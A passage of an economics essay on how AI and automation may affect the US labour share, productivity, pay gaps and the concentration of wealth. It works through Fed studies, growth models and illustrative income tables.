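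If this is right, the effects of technology and market power on the labour share cannot be fully separated, because some of the market power would not exist without the technology. Garga and Olivei's finding is also less reassuring for wages than it seems, because a role for technology is good for wages only to the extent that firms pass on their lower costs. The technology need not be AI, since warehouse software and industrial robots could produce the same pattern across industries.

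### Do the productivity gains come from AI?

US productivity has grown by 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019. The recent rate only matches the average since 1947.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve Board staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI has contributed little so far and that the recent pickup probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, takes the same view in Roytburg's article. He credits a decade of older automation, capital spending, and restraint in hiring after firms overhired during the recovery from the pandemic. He says AI has so far mainly concentrated the gains further in large firms.

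Industry data are consistent with this. In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter*, a Kansas City Fed bulletin, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) multiply each industry's productivity growth by its weight in the economy and compare the results with those for 2010 to 2019. They find that a small set of industries produced most of the productivity gains since late 2022. Industries that use more AI had faster productivity growth, but AI use explains little of the change in which industries drove national productivity growth.

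The fall in labour's share is therefore broader than the productivity gains. Richard Audoly, one of the New York Fed economists, told S&P Global (2026) that the share seems to be coming down across all industries. If AI were the main cause, we would expect to see the fall mostly where firms use AI heavily.

Tariffs may also have raised productivity. The Boston Fed (2026) found in an August brief that industries whose costs rose most because of the 2025 tariffs also had faster productivity growth, which helped them absorb the costs. Firms facing higher costs may have found ways to produce the same output with fewer hours of work. That would raise productivity without raising pay, and it would look much like automation in the national figures.

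We can compare this view with Korinek and colleagues' estimate that AI performs 1.4 percent of labour's work as of mid-2026. Their equations imply that AI has raised output per worker by 1.0 to 1.4 percent, assuming no new tasks, an unchanged rental rate, and firms that have already installed all the capital they want. Productivity grew by 7.7 percent between 2022 and 2025. Growth at the pre-pandemic rate would account for about 4.6 points of that, leaving roughly 3 points of additional growth. So AI cannot account for most of the total, but it could by now account for a noticeable part of the additional growth. The claim that the gains "predate AI" is safest for 2023 and 2024 and becomes less safe as AI use spreads.

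### Studies that relate AI to the labour share

Few researchers have studied how AI affects the labour share itself, and they disagree on whether AI raises or lowers it. Antonio Minniti, Klaus Prettner and Francesco Venturini compared European regions from 2000 onwards, using patents to measure AI innovation. They found that labour's share fell as a region's AI innovation grew.

By contrast, Zhu, Chen and Zhang found in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Income Share* that listed Chinese companies that used more AI-related terms in their annual reports paid a larger share of income to workers. The data cover 34,105 yearly observations of non-financial firms from 2008 to 2022. They measured AI use by counting how often 221 AI-related terms appeared in the section where managers discuss the business. The gain went mostly to ordinary employees rather than executives, and these firms employed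 more high-skilled workers without displacing many less skilled ones.

The reported size of the effect is hard to believe. A 10-percentage-point rise in "AI intensity" is associated with a 2.3-point rise in labour's share, which averages 13.2 percent. But AI intensity is measured as the logarithm of a word count. If 10 percentage points means 0.1 on that scale, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI intensity would raise labour's share by about 28 points, more than twice its average.

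The average of 13.2 percent is so low because Zhu and colleagues divide pay by revenue, which includes everything a firm buys from others and resells. Their measure and the true labour share can move in opposite directions. Suppose a firm starts to do some work with its own engineers and software that it used to buy from suppliers:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 100 |
| Purchases from other firms | 60 | 45 |
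| Value added | 40 | 55 |
| Pay | 13 | 16 |
| Pay as a share of revenue | 13% | 16% |
| Pay as a share of value added | 32.5% | 29.1% |

By the Chinese study's measure, labour gains 3 points. By the usual definition, it loses more than 3.

The two studies also measure different things. One counts AI patents and compares regions, while the other counts mentions of AI in annual reports and compares firms. A patent records an invention, and profits from the invention count as capital income wherever the inventing firm reports them. A mention in an annual report is closer to use, or at least to intended use, and companies building an AI system often hire engineers long before the system replaces anyone. The regional study also includes firms that lose business to AI users and any shift of output towards firms with low labour shares. The comparison of firms leaves both out, so labour's share could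 rise at the typical firm using AI and still fall across the region.

Neither result is enough to establish how generative AI affects the labour share. The Chinese data end in the year ChatGPT appeared, and the European patents mostly cover older kinds of AI, such as systems that classify images or predict demand.

### How much of the American fall could be due to AI

Axios reports that some researchers think AI is already squeezing workers' pay. Korinek and colleagues' equations imply that AI would have lowered labour's share by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points by mid-2026 if between half and three-quarters of the work AI does is automation, no new tasks have appeared and the rental rate has not changed. With half as many new tasks as automated ones, the fall would be only 0.1 to 0.2 points.

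The labour share has dropped by about 3.5 points since 2017 and by 0.9 points over the past year. Even the higher range would be roughly a tenth of the drop since 2017. It is not trivial compared with the past year's drop, but it built up over more than three years, and the latest annual revision changed a quarterly figure by more than that.

These equations cover only AI that does the work of its users' employees. The AI boom could also lower labour's share through the companies that supply AI and its hardware. Carollo and colleagues note that firms producing AI models now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output, and that prices have risen for data-centre products such as memory chips. A chipmaker that sells the same chips at higher prices earns more profit with the same staff, so labour's share falls even if no customer has automated a task. Nobody has yet separated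 this effect from the others in the national accounts, and it could reverse if chip prices fell.

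## Which workers and owners gain

Labour's share combines the income of all workers, although a programmer and a cleaner may fare very differently. Owners also differ from one another, and Krugman argues that these differences make a falling labour share a bigger problem. AI can narrow the pay gap between people in the same job while widening the gap between occupations, or between people who live on wages and those who live on capital.

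### People in the same job

In the customer-support study, novices' output rose by about a third, while the most experienced agents gained very little. Suppose a company pays $4 per resolved issue, and a novice resolves six an hour while an expert resolves nine. With the AI assistant, the novice resolves eight, so her hourly pay rises from $24 to $32. The expert still earns $36, so the expert's pay advantage shrinks from 50 percent to 12.5 percent.

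This happens only if pay rises with output. At the many companies that pay by the hour on a fixed scale, the novice still earns $24, and her employer or its customers keep the gain. If she can produce more at any employer, competition for staff should eventually raise her pay. But if the assistant also lets many more people do the job, employers don't need to offer more. The gap may instead close because companies won't pay experts much extra when beginners can do nearly as well. Althoff and Reichardt assume in their forecasts that every worker earns exactly what she adds to output. Payroll records show that base pay for young Americans in exposed jobs has hardly changed so far.

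For novices to gain, they also have to keep their jobs. If the company stops hiring them, everyone left on the payroll earns $36, and measured pay inequality within the occupation falls to zero. The people who would have earned $24 are worse off, but the occupation's pay statistics no longer include them. Firms that adopted Copilot cut junior hiring, so a narrower pay gap among their remaining engineers would not be evidence that AI had helped novices.

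AI can also widen pay gaps within a job when few workers have the skill to use it well, as in the first of Agrawal and colleagues' two models.

### Pay in different occupations

When firms need less of one occupation's work, how far its relative pay falls depends on how easily workers can move to other occupations. Suppose that, at current pay, firms want 10 percent fewer office workers relative to other workers, and that the elasticity of substitution between the two groups is 0.5, as in Humlum's estimate. If nobody can change occupation, office workers' relative pay has to fall by roughly 20 percent for firms to employ everyone. If the relative number of office workers shrinks by 5 percent, their relative pay has to fall by only about 10 percent. If it shrinks by 10 percent, relative pay doesn't change.

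In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, workers are slow to change occupations. By 2030, wages in office and professional occupations (including management and sales) are 11.5 percent lower than they would be without AI, while wages in all other occupations are 34 percent higher. Total pay in office and professional occupations is 31 percent lower, which implies that they employ about 22 percent fewer people. Some of these workers have moved to other occupations and others are unemployed. Electricians and builders gain because the economy needs more of their work and few office workers can compete with them for it.

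Whether this narrows or widens inequality depends on who earned more to begin with. The table applies the two percentages to three illustrative salaries.

| Worker | Pay without AI | Pay in the extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | $130,000 | $115,000 |
| Electrician | $65,000 | $87,100 |
| Office clerk | $45,000 | $39,800 |

The engineer earned twice as much as the electrician and now earns about a third more, but the electrician's lead over the clerk has grown from 44 percent to nearly 120 percent. The model can't show which effect is larger, because everyone within a group earns the same wage. In the long run, once enough people have changed jobs, the two groups earn the same. The gap in 2030 therefore reflects how slowly people change jobs, and anything that helps them do so faster would reduce it.

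AI would narrow pay gaps overall if it mainly displaced well-paid work, which there is some reason to expect. In slides on their study of CVs and job advertisements, Hampole and colleagues show that exposure to AI mostly rises with salary, and their list of the most exposed occupations includes management analysts and computer hardware engineers. By contrast, in 2022 Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed much of the rise in US wage inequality since 1980 to earlier automation, which had taken over routine tasks from workers who were not especially well paid to begin with. The mechanism is the same in both cases, but the prediction for AI differs because it assumes that machines will mainly take over the tasks of well-paid workers.

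However, exposure to AI is weaker evidence of who gains or loses than it looks. Hampole and colleagues found that the growth of firms that use AI can outweigh their shift away from highly paid occupations, so a highly paid occupation can gain even if it is the most exposed.

Althoff and Reichardt predict that the pay gap between high and low earners will narrow. In their middle scenario, pay near the top of the distribution (the 90th percentile) falls by 24 percent relative to pay near the bottom (the 10th). Verbal skills lose the most value, while manual and mathematical skills keep much of theirs. Among college subjects, law, political science and philosophy lose value, while engineering and architecture gain. Krugman has also become more worried about the rewards for traditionally valuable skills, though he is more sceptical of some extreme scenarios than he was.

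The cost of adopting AI nearly eliminates the rise in average wages and reduces the fall in wage inequality from 24 to 15 percent. Because the average barely changes while inequality still falls, many well-paid workers would almost certainly earn less than before. The fall in inequality is then mostly a transfer between workers, and those who trained for years may not see it as progress.

### How automation concentrates wealth

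In the models with a fixed return on capital, owners gain from automation only by saving more. *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) explains why automation could instead raise the return permanently, and why wealth would then become more concentrated.

They start from the observation that fortunes rarely last. A business fails, an heir spends everything, or someone dies without leaving a bequest. In the model, this happens to 4.5 percent of households a year, and each of them starts again with nothing but wages. Other households have to save enough to replace the lost capital. The more important capital is relative to wages, the more they need to save, and the higher the return that persuades them to do it. In the simplest version without growth, the long-run return is

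return = ρ + p × θ × net capital share

Here ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, p is the 4.5 percent rate at which fortunes dissipate, and θ measures how reluctant people are to consume less now and more later. Moll and colleagues set θ at 2, so a rise of ten percentage points in capital's net share raises the return by 0.9 points. If fortunes never dissipated, p would be zero and the return would stay at ρ regardless of automation.

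A higher return lets the households that keep their fortunes accumulate faster. Their total wealth, counting the value of their future wages, grows each year by p times the net capital share. The fraction of households that ever reach ten times their starting wealth works out as

10^(−1 ÷ net capital share)

That is one household in 10,000 with a net capital share of 25 percent, and about one in 720 with a share of 35 percent. Wealth becomes more concentrated even though every household earns the same return.

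At the lower share, though, a household would need about 200 years to get there, so the simple model describes dynasties better than individual people. Moll and colleagues therefore add risk. In their extended model, only 6.6 percent of households can invest in businesses, and some of these are lucky and grow rich much sooner. The other households hold safe bonds. Automation raises the return on business capital sharply but the return on bonds only slightly.

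In their model, if automation of routine jobs had caused the whole fall in the US labour share between 1980 and 2014, and had cut the cost of each automated task by 30 percent, wages at the 25th percentile would fall by 10 percent in the long run and wages at the 95th would rise by 7 percent. Total income, which includes income from capital, would diverge much more than wages.

| Position in the income distribution | Long-run change in income |
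|---|---|
| Below the 50th percentile | −5 to −10% |
| 50th to 80th percentile | Little change |
| Between the top 1% and the top 0.5% | +20% |
| Top 0.1% | +55% |

If the return on capital had been fixed, the same automation would have raised incomes by 10 to 18 percent throughout the distribution. Most of the inequality in the table therefore comes from assuming that the supply of capital is limited in the long run. That assumption is reasonable, and the supply is still assumed to be fairly elastic, but the results depend heavily on that elasticity, which economists know only roughly.

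Moll and colleagues estimate that the return on US business capital rose by 1 to 2 percentage points between 1970 and 2020. This is consistent with a theory of rising returns, even though the interest rate on safe assets has fallen for decades. The richest households also borrow to invest, so lower interest rates help them. On these estimates, the return on investors' wealth has risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points since 1980.

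Other evidence fits the model less well. Top incomes rose much faster than the model can explain, and wages contributed more to the rise. The model also cannot show that automation was the cause, since higher mark-ups or lower taxes on capital would concentrate wealth at the top just as much if they raised capital's after-tax share of income by the same amount. And if rich people save a larger share of their income than others do, as some research finds, a shift of income towards them would increase the supply of capital and hold down the return on it.

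The economist Thomas Piketty warned in 2014 of a spiral in which capital's share of income keeps rising as wealth accumulates. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* explains that many economists replied that capital can't replace labour easily enough for that to happen. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue that AI will make substitution easy once robots can do enough of what workers do. That is plausible for an economy with capable robots, but it is little help in predicting the next few years.

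### What a ten-point fall would do to household incomes

If labour's share falls from 60 to 50 percent and output stays the same, total wages fall by a sixth and capital income rises by a quarter. A household whose wages and capital income follow the average loses if it gets more than 60 percent of its income from wages. For example, a household with $76,000 in wages and $4,000 in capital income loses $12,700 in wages and gains $1,000 from its capital, so its total income falls by almost 15 percent. A household with $270,000 in wages and $730,000 in capital income gains about $137,000, or 14 percent.

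Few American households are near the dividing line, because ownership is so concentrated. The richest 1 percent held 32.5 percent of household wealth in the second quarter of 2026, the highest share since the series began in 1989, according to Federal Reserve data in *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026). The bottom half held 2.3 percent, mostly in mortgaged homes.

The next table divides capital income in proportion to these wealth shares, and wages according to assumed shares. In the last column, output rises by 20 percent, just enough to leave total wages unchanged.

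| Households, ranked by wealth | Share of wages (assumed) | Share of wealth | Change in income, same output | Change in income, output 20% higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | 30% | 2.3% | −15% | +2% |
| Next 40% | 42% | 28.8% | −4% | +16% |
| Next 9% | 20% | 36.4% | +6% | +27% |
| Top 1% | 8% | 32.5% | +14% | +37% |

The loss for the bottom half hardly depends on the assumed wage shares, because nearly all of its income comes from wages. The gains at the top are less certain, since some of the extra capital income would go to replacing worn-out equipment and some would go to foreign investors.

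But household wealth includes homes, whereas AI profits go to companies. Beren reports that the top 1 percent own about 51 percent of shares and investment funds, and the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026) puts the bottom half's holding at 1.1 percent. If all the extra capital income went to shareholders in these proportions, the top 1 percent would gain 24 percent instead of 14.

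Most people who own shares own too few for the income to make up for lost wages. *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025* (Beren, 2026) reports that 19 percent of families owned shares directly in 2025, with a typical holding of $30,000. The richest tenth own 88 percent of the shares that households hold outside retirement accounts, according to *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead* (Liverance, 2026). At a return of 6.5 percent, $30,000 earns $1,950 a year. Even if that income rose by a quarter, the extra $490 would replace less than a twentieth of the $12,700 in lost wages.

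Wealth can also shift before income does, because share prices reflect the profits investors expect. The net worth of the top 1 percent rose from $49.8 trillion to $55.0 trillion in the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Net Worth Held by the Top 1%* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026) attributes the recent rise in their share of wealth mainly to three years of stock-market gains. Moll and colleagues leave asset prices out of their model but suggest that including them could help explain why inequality has risen so fast.

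Recent income data do not show the same divergence. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) found that median family income rose by 7 percent after inflation while the mean fell by 6 percent, so income inequality decreased slightly. Each survey measures the previous year's income, so the comparison is between 2021 and 2024. A strong stock market may have inflated top incomes in 2021, and the data end before labour's share reached its latest lows. Even with these limits, the data are some evidence against the claim that AI has already widened income inequality in the United States.

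### Bargaining power, ownership or a larger total

The Economic Policy Institute blames slow wage growth on workers' loss of bargaining power and concludes that the best AI policy for workers is to strengthen their bargaining position. Stronger bargaining could make novices' pay rise with their output when AI makes them more productive, and it could recover income that firms keep as pure profit. It is less promising where firms compete and a machine costs almost as much as a worker, because higher wages would lead firms to give more tasks to machines. The case for strengthening bargaining therefore depends on how much of the fall in labour's share came from market power.

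In *The New Inequality*, Krugman (2026) argues that concentrated ownership of capital has replaced the returns to education as the main source of inequality. If so, sending more people to college will do little to reduce inequality. In October he added the concern that a falling labour share speeds up a slide into oligarchy, in which a small class of extremely wealthy people dominates both the economy and politics.

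Economists such as Tabarrok expect higher total output to make the problem manageable, and the table partly supports them. With output 20 percent higher, even the bottom half gains a little before any redistribution, and a transfer of about 2.8 percent of GDP would restore its original share of income. That transfer is affordable, but Krugman's argument gives a reason to doubt it would happen, since the people who would have to pay for it are gaining political influence. He and Tabarrok could disagree about whether it would happen even if they agreed on all the economics in this section.

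Another response is to give workers capital. The New Republic published an argument that displaced workers should own the machines that replaced them, because a cheque cannot replace the identity that came with the work. At a return of 6.5 percent, the household that lost $12,700 in wages would need about $195,000 of capital to replace that income.

A one-time grant would also have only a temporary effect if Moll and colleagues are right that 4.5 percent of households lose their fortunes each year. Half of the recipients would lose the grant within about 15 years, and wealth would eventually return to its old distribution. In their model, a permanent tax on capital income would have a lasting effect because it lowers the after-tax return that lets large fortunes grow. It would also reduce the supply of capital, and therefore output and wages, unless the government invested the revenue.
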